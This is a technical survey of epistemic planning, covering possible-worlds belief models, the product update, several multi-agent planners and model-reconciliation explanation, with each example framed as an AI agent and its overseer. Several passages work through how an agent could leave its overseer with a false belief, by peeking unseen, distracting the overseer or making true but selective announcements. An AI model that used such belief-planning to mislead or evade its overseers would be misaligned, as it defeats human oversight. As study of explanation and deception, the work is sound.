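# Formal planning over an overseer's beliefs and deceptive capability in AI

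## Planning when the goal is what someone else believes

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. In epistemic planning, the goal can specify both facts and what other agents believe, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Bolander and Andersen introduced the version most relevant here in 2011 by combining planning with dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how events change what agents know and believe. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) lists coordination, communication and secrecy among the interactions such a planner can model.

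Secrecy matters when one agent supervises another. An overseer is a person or program that observes an agent, judges what it does and can correct or stop it. An agent that can work out what its overseer believes could use this to inform the overseer, by finding and correcting a misunderstanding. It could also use this to mislead the overseer, by leaving a known misunderstanding uncorrected or creating a new one. Both uses require a model of the overseer's beliefs and a prediction of how each available action would change them. Distinguishing informing from misleading requires a fairly exact account of what a plan is, what a belief is, and how an action changes a belief.

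### Classical planning

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) develops the theory through the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as that the father is at home and the present is at the post office. An action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and an effect, which lists the facts it makes true or false. To pick up the present, the father must be where it is and not already have it. The effect is that he has the present.

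A classical planning problem consists of a set of possible facts, a set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a goal φ. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state where φ holds, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken. Actions often have costs, which are non-negative numbers representing time, money or effort. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. When every action has cost 1, the cost of a plan is the number of actions in it.

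In Bolander's example, a father has to go to the post office, pick up a present for his daughter and bring it home. He can wrap it at the post office or at home. Both plans take four steps, and classical planning gives no basis for choosing between them. But the present is supposed to be a surprise, so Bolander adds to the goal the condition that the daughter must not know her father has a present. If she is at home and sees everything that happens there, only the plan of wrapping it at the post office works. A classical state cannot represent this condition, because it records where things are but not who is aware of it.

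### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Logicians write Bᵢφ for "agent i believes φ" and Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ". Since φ can itself contain B or K, the notation can express beliefs about what others believe or know. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Ann, who e-mails Bob about a dinner. Once Bob has read the message, he knows about the dinner and knows that Ann knows, but Ann cannot assume that he has read it. If he replies and she reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but Bob cannot assume that she has read his reply.

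The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of operators nested inside one another. If o is the overseer, a is the agent and p is some fact, then Bₒp has depth 1 and BₒBₐp, "the overseer believes that the agent believes p", has depth 2. Joining beliefs with "and" doesn't increase the depth, so Bₒp ∧ Bₐp still has depth 1.

The usual account of what makes such a formula true goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An unsure agent considers several worlds possible, each a way things might be, and believes whatever is true in all of them. With more than one agent, each world must also specify what every agent would consider possible in it, because other agents' uncertainty is part of how things are. The model represents this with links. A link for agent i from world w to world v means that in w, agent i considers v possible.

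An epistemic state consists of a set of worlds W, a set of links Rᵢ for each agent i, a valuation V specifying which facts hold in each world, and one world marked as the actual one. Bᵢφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world v with w Rᵢ v. To evaluate BₒBₐp, one follows the overseer's links from the actual world, then the agent's links from each world reached, and checks whether p holds at the end of every path. One such structure holds all the agents' beliefs at every depth, and *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) gives efficiency as the reason for using it, because a planner only has to update this one structure action by action to predict the effect of a whole plan.

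Knowledge and belief differ in the links they require between worlds. Knowledge requires every world to have a link to itself for agent i. The actual world is then always among those the agent considers possible, so anything true in all of them is actually true, and knowledge cannot be false. Belief does not require these self-links, so the actual world may be missing from the set and the agent may believe something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka and others treat this as the defining difference between the two. Logicians usually still require beliefs to be consistent, which means the agent must consider at least one world possible and so never believes a contradiction. Belief is the safer notion to use for overseers, since *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates* points out that real sensors and actions are often uncertain,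 which leaves agents with beliefs at best.

Under this definition, a person believes whatever holds in all their possible worlds, so they also believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, however remote. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and no human overseer reasons this completely. A planner that uses this logic will tend to assume the overseer makes inferences that a tired reviewer would miss, which can make an honest explanation fail as easily as a misleading one.

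### How an action changes beliefs

Looking into a box changes what the looker believes, but not what is in the box. It may also change what a bystander believes about the looker, depending on what the bystander noticed. Dynamic epistemic logic represents this by giving actions the same structure as states. An epistemic action is a set of possible events, with links for each agent. A link for agent i from event e to event f means that while e is happening, agent i considers it possible that f is happening. Each event has a precondition, and a postcondition for any facts it changes. One event is marked as the actual one.

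The product update, written ⊗, applies an action to a state. It pairs each world with each event that could happen in that world, and these pairs are the new worlds. An agent considers a second pair possible from a first if it already considered the second world possible from the first, and now considers the second event possible from the first. In other words, an agent can rule out an alternative either by what it believed before or by what it has just observed. Writing Qᵢ for the links between events:

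- the new worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that the precondition of e is true at w;
- (w, e) has a link for agent i to (v, f) exactly when w Rᵢ v and e Qᵢ f;
- the facts at (w, e) are those at w, as altered by the postcondition of e;
- the new actual world is the old actual world paired with the actual event.

An epistemic planning problem has the same form as a classical one. It has an initial epistemic state s₀, a finite set of epistemic actions and a goal formula φ, which may now contain belief operators. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, each applicable in turn, such that φ is true in s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, show that such problems are strictly a special case of classical planning, with epistemic states in place of sets of facts. Working planners, such as the one in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through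 GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025), use the same operators and possible-worlds structures.

### The coin in the box

A coin lies tails up in a closed box. Neither the agent nor the overseer knows this, and each knows that the other doesn't know. The overseer looks away for a moment and the agent peeks. This case comes from *DELPHIC* (Burigana, Felli and Montali, 2023), and the only changes here are that the coin is tails up instead of heads up and that there is an overseer.

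Let t stand for "the coin lies tails up". The initial state has two worlds, w₁ and w₂. The proposition t is true in w₁, the actual world, and false in w₂. In each world, both parties consider both worlds possible.

The peek has two events. Event e₁, in which the agent sees tails, is what really happens, and its precondition is t. In e₂ nothing happens, which is possible in any world. Neither event moves the coin. The agent can tell the two events apart, so its links run from e₁ to e₁ and from e₂ to e₂. The overseer is looking elsewhere and believes that nothing is happening while the agent peeks, so the overseer's only link from each event goes to e₂.

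Two worlds and two events make four pairs. The pair (w₂, e₁) is impossible because nobody can see tails when the coin lies heads up, so three worlds remain.

| New world | Coin | Agent considers possible | Overseer considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (w₁, e₁), actual | tails | v₁ | v₂, v₃ |
| v₂ = (w₁, e₂) | tails | v₂, v₃ | v₂, v₃ |
| v₃ = (w₂, e₂) | heads | v₂, v₃ | v₂, v₃ |

In the actual world v₁ the agent considers only v₁ possible, so it believes t, and rightly: it knows the coin is tails. The overseer considers v₂ and v₃ possible. The coin lies differently in these two, so the overseer still has no opinion about it, which is no mistake. In both of them, however, the agent is as ignorant as it was at the start. The overseer therefore believes that the agent does not know how the coin lies:

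Bₒ(¬Bₐt ∧ ¬Bₐ¬t)

This is false because the overseer no longer considers the actual world, v₁, possible, as its absence from the overseer's column in the table shows. Before the peek, everyone's links included the actual world, so everything the overseer believed was true. v₁ and v₂ agree about the coin and differ only in what the agent has learned, which is why two ways for a coin to lie can require three worlds.

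The overseer kept believing something that had been true after the agent made it false. This happened without anyone saying anything or the overseer forming a new belief.

The agent is not mistaken about any of this. Its only link from v₁ leads back to v₁, so it believes that the overseer believes that the agent does not know how the coin lies, which is a belief of depth 3. Before peeking, the agent cannot tell whether it will see heads or tails, but it can predict that the overseer will be mistaken. Bolander represents uncertainty about what the agent will see by marking several worlds and events as candidates for the actual one. Adding an event "the agent sees heads" gives four worlds after the update, two of them candidates. In both, the agent has learned how the coin lies and the overseer believes that it has not.

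All of this depends on the links of the action, which represent what each party notices. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2018), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, compare two cases: Anne looks at a coin without Bill noticing, or she looks while Bill watches her but cannot see the coin. Anne learns the same thing in both cases. In the second, Bill learns nothing about which side is up, but he correctly comes to believe that Anne knows. A planner will therefore predict a false belief or a true one depending on whether its model includes the other party noticing the action. If it predicts a false belief but the overseer in fact saw the agent's reflection in a window, the prediction is wrong.

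### Concealment, ignorance and the goal

True statements can create false beliefs, just as a silent peek can. Aucher and Bolander give a planner the goal of getting two agents to know p without either knowing that the other knows it. The solution is to tell each agent p privately, one after the other. Each hears a single true sentence and ends up falsely believing that the other has not heard it.

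Keeping someone ignorant differs from giving them a false belief, and it doesn't require hidden actions. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a puzzle in which Alice and Betty each hold three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve holds the remaining card. Alice and Betty can learn each other's cards using only truthful announcements that Eve hears, yet Eve still cannot work out who holds what, and she knows that she can't. The overseer in the coin example is worse off, with a mistaken view of what the agent knows and no reason to check it.

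Goals about another agent's beliefs are routine in this field. The coin in the box is a standard test problem, and *E-PDDL* (2021) lists its actions as opening the box, peeking, announcing the coin's position, and signalling to or distracting another agent. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) describes the typical goals as having some agents learn the coin's position while others either know that those agents have learned it or remain unaware.

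Two tasks with these actions can lead to the same false belief through different goals. In the first, the goal is only that the agent learn how the coin lies, and the overseer is already looking away. The shortest plan is to peek, and the overseer's false belief is a by-product rather than part of the goal. In the second, the overseer is watching, and the goal also requires that the overseer not believe the agent has learned anything. The agent must now distract the overseer first, which adds an action to the plan. Both plans leave the overseer with the same false belief about the agent, and formal definitions of deception differ on whether either plan, or both, should count.

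An agent that informs and an agent that misleads use the same update rule. There are three main views of what this means for oversight. The first is that modelling an overseer's beliefs is mainly useful for explanation, because an agent can correct a misunderstanding only if it can represent it. The second is that explanation and deception are the same computation under different constraints, so anyone who builds an agent that can do one has very nearly built an agent that can do the other. The third is that systems can mislead an overseer without any planning over beliefs, so the absence of such a planner offers little reassurance.

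## How planners represent and search nested beliefs

The product update predicts how one action changes everyone's beliefs. To find a plan, a program has to try many sequences of actions. The simplest method is breadth-first search, which applies every available action to the initial state, checks whether any result satisfies the goal, and, if none does, repeats the process from each result. Ten actions allow up to a hundred two-step plans and a million six-step plans. Classical planners face the same growth in the number of states, but each of their states stays the same size. An epistemic state can grow at every step, because the update pairs its worlds with the events of the action.

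Most planners for nested belief deal with this by restricting what they represent. The restrictions affect which of an overseer's mistakes a planner can predict, and what it predicts the overseer will believe after discovering one. An agent that explains itself needs to predict this change in belief because explaining often means telling people they were wrong, and an agent that misleads needs to predict it to tell whether the overseer will still hold a false belief after what they see next.

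### Searching over possible worlds

The epistemic forward planners (EFP) search directly over possible-worlds models. In *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Fabiano (2019) aims for a planner that handles the whole language of belief. Formulas can nest beliefs to any depth and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". They can also express common belief, meaning that everyone in a group believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. An action can change a fact, sense a fact or announce one.

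Later versions keep states small by merging worlds in which exactly the same formulas are true. This doesn't shrink the state in the coin example, because any two of its three worlds differ on at least one formula. Fabiano reported that planning with the full language was feasible only for very short plans. The search may also never end, since *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* confirms that no algorithm can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists.

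Possible-worlds models represent false beliefs well when those beliefs arise because someone didn't see a change. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne task to test whether people can reason about such beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Children under four usually have trouble predicting that Sally will look in the basket. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) models the story as four updates, one for each event, and in the final state Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

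A problem arises when someone with a false belief learns the truth. Suppose that in the coin example the agent openly and truthfully announces that it knows the coin lies tails up. An open announcement is an action with a single event, whose precondition is the announced formula, here Bₐt. Only v₁ satisfies it, so only v₁ remains. The overseer's links from v₁ led only to v₂ and v₃, which are gone, so the overseer now considers no world possible. In this logic, people believe whatever is true in all the worlds they consider possible, so the overseer believes everything, including that the coin lies heads up.

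*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) describes this as a general problem for planners built on the product update. Every goal about the overseer's beliefs holds after the announcement, so a planner that checks only whether its goal formula holds would count the announcement as both a successful explanation and a successful deception.

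Logicians fix this by ranking worlds by plausibility. People believe what is true in the most plausible worlds still open to them. If an observation rules out those worlds, they fall back on less plausible ones. In the coin example, this works only if the overseer already considered a secret peek unlikely but possible. Whoever writes the model has to supply these rankings.

### Learned heuristics

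A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, so that a planner can explore promising states first. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* trains a graph neural network to compute one for deep, a new version of EFP. Such a network gives each node of a graph a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the neighbours' lists and the labels on the connecting edges. An epistemic state is already a graph, with worlds as nodes and each agent's links as labelled edges.

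To get training data, deep explores small problems down to a fixed depth, finds the states where the goal holds, and works backwards to label other states with their distance from the nearest goal state. It prunes branches at random because, with ten actions and plans of 25 steps, a full search could generate up to 10²⁵ states. The training set leaves out states from which the search found no goal, and limits the share of states at any one distance so that the many states close to a goal don't dominate. The network takes the goal as input along with the state, because a network trained on states alone learned distances useful only for problems with the same goal.

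During planning, deep expands the state with the lowest sum of predicted remaining distance and steps already taken. This ranking solved 75 of 79 problems, while ranking by predicted distance alone solved 49. The main comparison is with blind breadth-first search, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. State counts and times are means over the middle half of the problems that both methods solved.

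| Training | Search | Solved | States expanded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same type of problem | learned heuristic | 59 of 66 | 64 | 1.0 s |
| On the same type of problem | blind | 61 of 66 | 242 | 0.9 s |
| On two types, tested across all | learned heuristic | 55 of 59 | 288 | 4.1 s |
| On two types, tested across all | blind | 55 of 59 | 389 | 1.4 s |

The network guides the search to fewer states, but evaluating each one takes so long that this saves no time. The paper's claim of better scalability therefore holds for the number of states, but not yet for running time or problems solved. The paper attributes the slowness to deep evaluating states one at a time instead of in batches, which is fixable. A weakness that may be harder to fix is that similar-looking states can need very different plans. Because of this, the learned heuristic solved 8 of 12 problems in a set with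 few valid plans, while blind search solved 10. The network did better against four older hand-built heuristics, solving 64 of 75 problems, while the best of the four solved 62.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) shrinks the states by setting a limit b on the modal depth of the formulas that the planner can evaluate. After each action, the algorithm replaces the new state with the smallest state that agrees with it on every formula of depth b or less.

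In the coin example, the planner keeps all three worlds when b = 2. When b = 1, it only has to preserve what each party believes about the coin. The coin lies the same way in v₁ and v₂, so the planner can redirect the overseer's link from v₂ to v₁ and needs only two worlds. The overseer still has no opinion about the coin, but the model no longer includes the overseer's false belief about the agent, which has depth 2. When b = 0, the model represents no beliefs and has a single world, in which the coin lies tails up.

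The algorithm starts with b equal to the depth of the goal. Shrinking a state can discard information that a later action needs, for instance if the agent may announce t only when it believes t. The algorithm therefore records the depth up to which each state is reliable. This depth stays at b until shrinking loses information, and from then on each action lowers it by the depth of the action's conditions. If this depth would fall below the depth of the goal, the algorithm abandons that branch. If no branch leads to a plan, the algorithm starts again with b + 1.

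Every plan found this way is correct in the full model. If a plan of length u exists, the algorithm finds one by the time b reaches cu + o, where c is the greatest depth in any action's conditions and o is the depth of the goal.

On standard test problems, including the coin in the box, the algorithm was faster than the baseline, a breadth-first search that merges only indistinguishable worlds. The two usually generated about the same number of states, so the algorithm seems to be faster because its states are smaller. Bolander and colleagues also devised a problem to show the algorithm's strengths. An agent has to turn on several switches, each in the presence of a different supervisor, while everyone else believes nothing has happened. With eight switches, the algorithm took 16 seconds and the baseline took 5 minutes. With nine, the algorithm took 3 minutes, and the baseline had found no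 solution after 30 minutes.

The goal in this problem involves only the switches, so the planner works with b = 0. Each step of its plan gives the absent supervisors a false belief, but the states it searches don't include these beliefs. A planner can therefore mislead people as a side effect, without representing what they believe.

### Compiling beliefs into facts

*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) represents each nested belief as an ordinary fact instead of using possible worlds. "The overseer believes that the agent does not believe t" becomes a single symbol, which a classical planner can handle like any other fact, such as "the present is at the post office".

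The permitted beliefs follow the grammar φ ::= p | Bᵢφ | ¬φ. Each one is a string of belief operators, with or without a negation in front of each, that ends in a basic fact (an atom) or its negation. "And" and "or" cannot occur inside a belief. With p atoms there are 2p strings of depth 0, namely each atom and its negation. Adding one more operator at the front multiplies the number by 2n, because it can belong to any of n agents and may or may not have a negation. Up to depth d the total is

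2p × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵈ).

With five atoms and two agents, such as an AI and its overseer, there are 50 facts up to depth 1, 210 up to depth 2 and 850 up to depth 3. With five atoms, the formula also matches the figures that Muise and colleagues report for a test problem called Corridor: 70 facts for three agents at depth 1, 150 for seven agents at depth 1, and 2,590 for three agents at depth 3. These counts include repetitions such as BᵢBᵢp, which in this logic means the same as Bᵢp. Without repetitions, the two-agent count would fall from 210 to 130 at depth 2 and from 850 to 290 at depth 3.

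A classical planner has no notion that these symbols are related, so nothing would stop it from making Bₒt and Bₒ¬t true together. The compiler prevents this by adding further effects to each action:

- An action that makes Bₒt true also makes ¬Bₒ¬t true, since beliefs must be consistent, and deletes both Bₒ¬t and ¬Bₒt.
- If the planning agent is unsure whether the condition for an effect holds, it stops believing that the effect is absent. Someone unsure whether a speaker is trustworthy can no longer be certain that what the speaker said is false.
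- The modeller can state the condition under which each agent notices an action, such as being in the same room. The compiler then generates the changes in belief for those who notice.

If the overseer isn't watching when the agent peeks, the noticing condition fails and Bₒ¬Bₐt stays in place. The agent now believes t, so the overseer's belief is false. An announcement that makes BₒBₐt true corrects this. It also deletes Bₒ¬Bₐt, so the overseer doesn't end up with contradictory beliefs, which would commit it to believing everything.

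All the facts describe what the planning agent believes, so the agent can be wrong about the overseer. To reason as the overseer would, the agent selects the facts that begin with Bₒ, removes that operator, and plans from the resulting facts. By repeating this step, the agent can answer questions such as whether the overseer believes that the agent believes a plan exists. An agent could use this to work out what its overseer expects it to do.

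Because the language bans "or", it cannot directly express a belief that is important for oversight. An overseer who sees the agent peek, but cannot see the coin, believes that the agent knows which way it lies, written Bₒ(Bₐt ∨ Bₐ¬t). To represent this belief, the modeller has to add a separate atom such as "the agent has looked". An overseer who missed the peek wrongly believes that the agent doesn't know, which the language can express as Bₒ¬Bₐt and Bₒ¬Bₐ¬t.

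Most of the time this method takes is spent on compilation. For three agents in Corridor, going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised the total time from 1.1 to 38.8 seconds, while the search took 0.01 seconds in both cases. Muise and colleagues also created Grapevine, a problem in which agents move between two rooms and tell secrets to whoever is present. Some of its goals are misconceptions, such as one agent believing another's secret while the secret's owner thinks the first agent doesn't believe it.

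Muise and colleagues hoped to save time by generating only the facts relevant to the goal. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of theory of mind for agents in simulated homes, has a compiler that takes a similar approach. One of the benchmark's goals is for a first agent to know that a second agent knows that a bowl is on a table. The compiler creates a fact for each agent's knowledge about the bowl and another for the first agent's knowledge about the second, then rewrites the goal using ordinary facts.

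Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) object in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* that planners based on compilation cannot handle "or" and produce only fixed sequences of actions. Their planner, MEPK, accepts any belief formula in goals, preconditions and effects. Its plans branch on what the agent senses, such as whether a coin it peeks at shows heads or tails. MEPK uses one procedure to update beliefs when the world changes and another to revise mistaken beliefs. Huang and colleagues say their experiments show that the approach is viable.

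### Computing beliefs from what each agent has seen

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) presents the latest version of a planner that stores the sequence of ordinary states a plan passes through, rather than storing beliefs. It works out a belief only when a goal or precondition mentions it.

In the original 2022 version, a function picks out the part of the current state that each agent can see, and agents know what they see. To find what the overseer knows about the agent's knowledge, the planner takes the part of the state that the overseer can see, then narrows it to what the agent can see. The result is always part of the actual state, so agents in this version cannot hold false beliefs.

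The next version adds memory. For each variable, the planner finds the last time the agent saw it and assumes that its value hasn't changed since. But the planner drops the belief if the agent doesn't see the variable now and would be able to if it still had the remembered value. When Sally looks into the empty basket, she stops believing that the marble is there and has no belief about where it is until she sees it. Hu and colleagues call the result a justified perspective because each belief rests on something the agent has seen. For nested beliefs, the planner computes one agent's perspective and applies the next agent's function to it.

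Sometimes the planner has to guess what another agent saw. *Seen Is Believing*, a doctoral thesis on this method (Hu, 2025), gives an example in which a box contains the number 6. The first person to look into the box, whom we can treat as the overseer, then turns away. The agent looks next, sees 6, and watches the number drop to 5. The agent has no record of the number when the overseer looked, so the model fills in the first value the agent saw afterwards, which is 6. The agent correctly concludes that the overseer still believes the number is 6.

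The rule can also give the wrong answer. In an example by Hu and colleagues, the number is 2 when the first person looks, and a hidden third party lowers it to 1 before the second person looks. If the first person is the overseer and the second is the agent, the agent sees 1 and concludes that the overseer believes the number is 1, when the overseer still believes it is 2. Even an agent whose goal was to correct its overseer's false beliefs would therefore leave this one uncorrected.

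In this model, new observations replace old ones, so it can handle people who learn that they were wrong. It cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty, because each variable has one remembered value or none. For example, nobody can believe that a number is either 1 or 2 without believing one of the two. But the language has an operator for seeing, so it allows formulas such as "the overseer believes that the agent sees the coin" and can express the watched peek, which the compiled language cannot.

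The time needed to evaluate an individual agent's nested belief grows only in proportion to its depth. Common belief takes longer to evaluate in the worst case, though in the experiments the computation settled after an average of between 1.7 and 3.5 rounds. In Grapevine, goals with one to four nested levels of common belief took 0.13, 0.32, 0.67 and 1.36 seconds. A different goal required everyone to believe that everyone believed a secret, without the secret becoming common belief. It took 152 seconds, with a six-step plan and a search through 8,997 states. This planner used blind search, and long plans slowed it more than deeply nested beliefs did.

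Hu also tested the knowledge-only version on the gossip problem, in which people exchange secrets by telephone and the goals concern who knows what others know. The computer ran out of memory with three people at depth 3 when all the nested knowledge was stored. Storing only the list of calls and computing knowledge as needed worked for five people at depth 5.

Hu compared this with a specialised tool that compiles gossip problems for a classical planner. When the goal was a single piece of knowledge at depth 5 among five people, Hu's method took 8 seconds and the compiler 451. When the goal covered all nested knowledge at that depth, Hu's method took 559 seconds and the compiler 60. Hu describes the two as similar on goals of the second type, but this understates the compiler's advantage at the largest size. Computing beliefs on demand is faster when the goal mentions few of them, as it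 would for an agent concerned with what one overseer believes about one matter.

### Observation and revision

Engesser and colleagues designed a small language for describing people who hold false beliefs and then observe the truth. It describes an agent's attitude to a fact with two yes-or-no properties. The agent has a true belief if it is right about whether the fact holds, and a mere belief if it has an opinion but isn't observing the fact. An agent with a true belief that isn't a mere belief is observing the fact, and so knows it. An agent with both is right by luck, one with only a mere belief has a false belief, and one with neither has no opinion.

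In the Sally-Anne task, Sally first observes the marble. When she leaves, her belief about where it is becomes a mere belief, but it is still true. A change in a fact reverses the truth of every mere belief about it, so Sally's belief becomes false when Anne moves the marble. If Sally looks again, her belief becomes true and stops being a mere belief, so two changes of value are enough to revise it.

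The language also handles second-order versions of the task. In one, Sally secretly starts watching through the window before Anne moves the marble and sees everything, so Anne wrongly believes that Sally is mistaken about where it is. Like the overseer in the coin example, Anne is wrong about what another party has found out. In another version, Anne notices Sally at the window and corrects her own belief. Such stories can be turned into planning problems, and Engesser and colleagues suggest asking whether a plan can give one agent a false belief while keeping another's beliefs correct.

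For five atoms and two agents, this representation needs 65 facts up to depth 2, while the compilation by Muise and colleagues needs 210. But its maximum depth is 2, agents never forget anything, and the only actions are changing facts and starting or stopping observation.

This language also has trouble with an ordinary case of supervision. If the overseer can see that the agent isn't looking at something, the language implies that the overseer also learns whether the agent's belief about it is right, wrong or absent. A real overseer would often know where the agent is looking without knowing what it believes.

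The overseer's false belief in the coin example has depth 2, which every approach here that represents false belief can handle. An agent that wants to hide what it knows from one overseer therefore doesn't need the most general planners. The table compares the approaches. In it, "or" means believing that one of several things is true without having a belief about which one.

| Approach | What it can express | Depth limit | How a false belief arises | When someone learns the truth |
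|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible-worlds search (EFP) | any combination of beliefs, including "or" and common belief | none | the person no longer considers the actual world possible | may end up believing everything, unless the model ranks worlds by plausibility |
| Depth-bounded search (Bolander and colleagues) | any combination of beliefs up to the current bound | starts at the depth of the goal and rises until a plan is found | as in possible-worlds search, if the belief is within the bound | as in possible-worlds search |
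| Compilation into facts (Muise and colleagues) | strings of beliefs without "or" | fixed in advance | an old belief stays in place because the person missed a change | the new belief overwrites the old one |
| MEPK (Huang and colleagues) | any combination of beliefs, including "or" | none | its logic of belief permits false beliefs | a separate procedure revises the belief |
| Justified perspectives (Hu and colleagues) | seen or remembered values, seeing and common belief, without "or" | none | a remembered value is out of date | the latest observation replaces the memory |
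| Observation and revision (Engesser and colleagues) | whether someone is right, wrong or without an opinion about a fact | 2 | a fact changes while the person isn't observing it | observing the fact makes the belief true |

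## The case that modelling an overseer's beliefs serves explanation

An agent can choose the best plan available and still look mistaken to an overseer who has different information about the task. The overseer may see a shorter route that the agent seems to have missed, or a step that seems to serve no purpose. Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti and Sarath Sreedharan, who developed this line of work at Arizona State University, argue that an agent can explain such a plan only if it has a model of how the overseer sees the task.

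Earlier planners explained a plan by showing that it was correct in their own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows the system well, but it doesn't help an overseer who pictures the task differently. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) compares the agent to a physician, who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague. To adapt its explanations like this, the agent needs the overseer's mental model, meaning the overseer's picture of the agent's task, abilities and goals.

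An agent can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the overseer expects, which the group calls explicable planning. But the expected plan may be far less efficient than the agent's best one, or may not work at all. By explaining, the agent can keep its plan and change the overseer's mental model instead.

### Changing the mental model until the plan looks optimal

Let Mₐ be the agent's model of the task and Mₒ the overseer's mental model. Each is a classical planning problem. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and is infinite if π doesn't work in M. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of both models and a plan π that is optimal in the agent's model, so that C(π, Mₐ) = C*(Mₐ).

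To compare the models, Chakraborti and colleagues break each one into elementary statements, such as "the block starts at location 1", "moving requires a tucked arm" or "the goal is to have the block at location 2". Let D be the set of corrections that would turn Mₒ into Mₐ. Each correction adds one statement from the agent's model or removes one that isn't in it. An explanation E is a selection of corrections from D. It is complete if

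C(π, Mₒ + E) = C*(Mₒ + E),

where Mₒ + E is the mental model after the corrections. The overseer can then find no cheaper plan. This covers every alternative at once, so a complete explanation answers the question "why this plan and not that one?" whichever other plan the overseer has in mind.

All the corrections must come from the agent's own model, so the agent never says anything it believes to be false. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this requirement the planner could also deceive. If the agent is wrong about the task, its explanation passes the error on, but the overseer can reject the corrections and correct the agent's model instead.

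The models include goals, so the agent may explain its plan by revealing a goal the overseer didn't know it had. The plan then looks optimal for that goal, but the overseer may still have good reason to stop it. Completeness only ensures that the overseer can make sense of a plan.

### Minimal explanations and later information

Telling the overseer every correction in D always gives a complete explanation, because the mental model then matches the agent's own model. But the list may be long, and most of it may be irrelevant to the plan. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the mental model.

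Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, so that it doesn't topple over. Its task is to carry a block to another location. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put down the block. The overseer expects the same plan without the tucking, because their mental model lacks three facts:

- moving requires a tucked arm;
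- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The first fact alone is a minimally complete explanation. Once the overseer knows that the robot can't move with its arm out, they see that it needs four actions, which is the number in its plan. If the overseer later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso, they will think the robot has to crouch as a separate step. The plan they had accepted will no longer seem to work, although everything they have learned is true.

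A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set E for which the plan is optimal in Mₒ + E′ for every E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D, so the plan must look optimal once the overseer is given E and after any further true corrections. For Fetch, it consists of the second and third facts, and the plan still looks optimal if the overseer later learns the first. The minimally complete explanation isn't part of the monotonic one in this example, so an agent can't always start with the shorter explanation and extend it later without saying more than necessary.

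After hearing the monotonic explanation, the overseer might still ask why the robot tucks its arm instead of crouching. The definition doesn't require an answer, because both plans take the same number of steps.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the mental model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, running a planner each time to check whether the agent's plan has become optimal. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts from the agent's model and looks for the largest set of corrections it can safely leave out. With n differences between the models, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections. On four block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

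The explanations were often short. In block-stacking and rover problems with ten differences, minimally complete explanations needed one to three corrections and monotonic ones needed one to five. In a logistics domain with five differences, both kinds needed four or five corrections, so they left out at most one difference.

Sometimes the overseer expects a plan where none exists. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends model reconciliation to this case. Hybrid systems combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a water level. The method looks for small sets of constraints that cannot all hold, and uses them to explain to the overseer why the problem has no solution.

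### The building search

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot searching a building after a disaster while a commander oversees it from outside. Both start with the same map, but only the robot sees what has changed. The commander expects the robot to get from P1 to P17 by going through P7 and along a corridor through P15 and P16. The robot instead plans to go through P2 and P3 and approach P17 from the other side. The commander believes fire blocks the way from P2 to P3, so to the commander the robot seems to be ignoring a good route and heading for a dead end.

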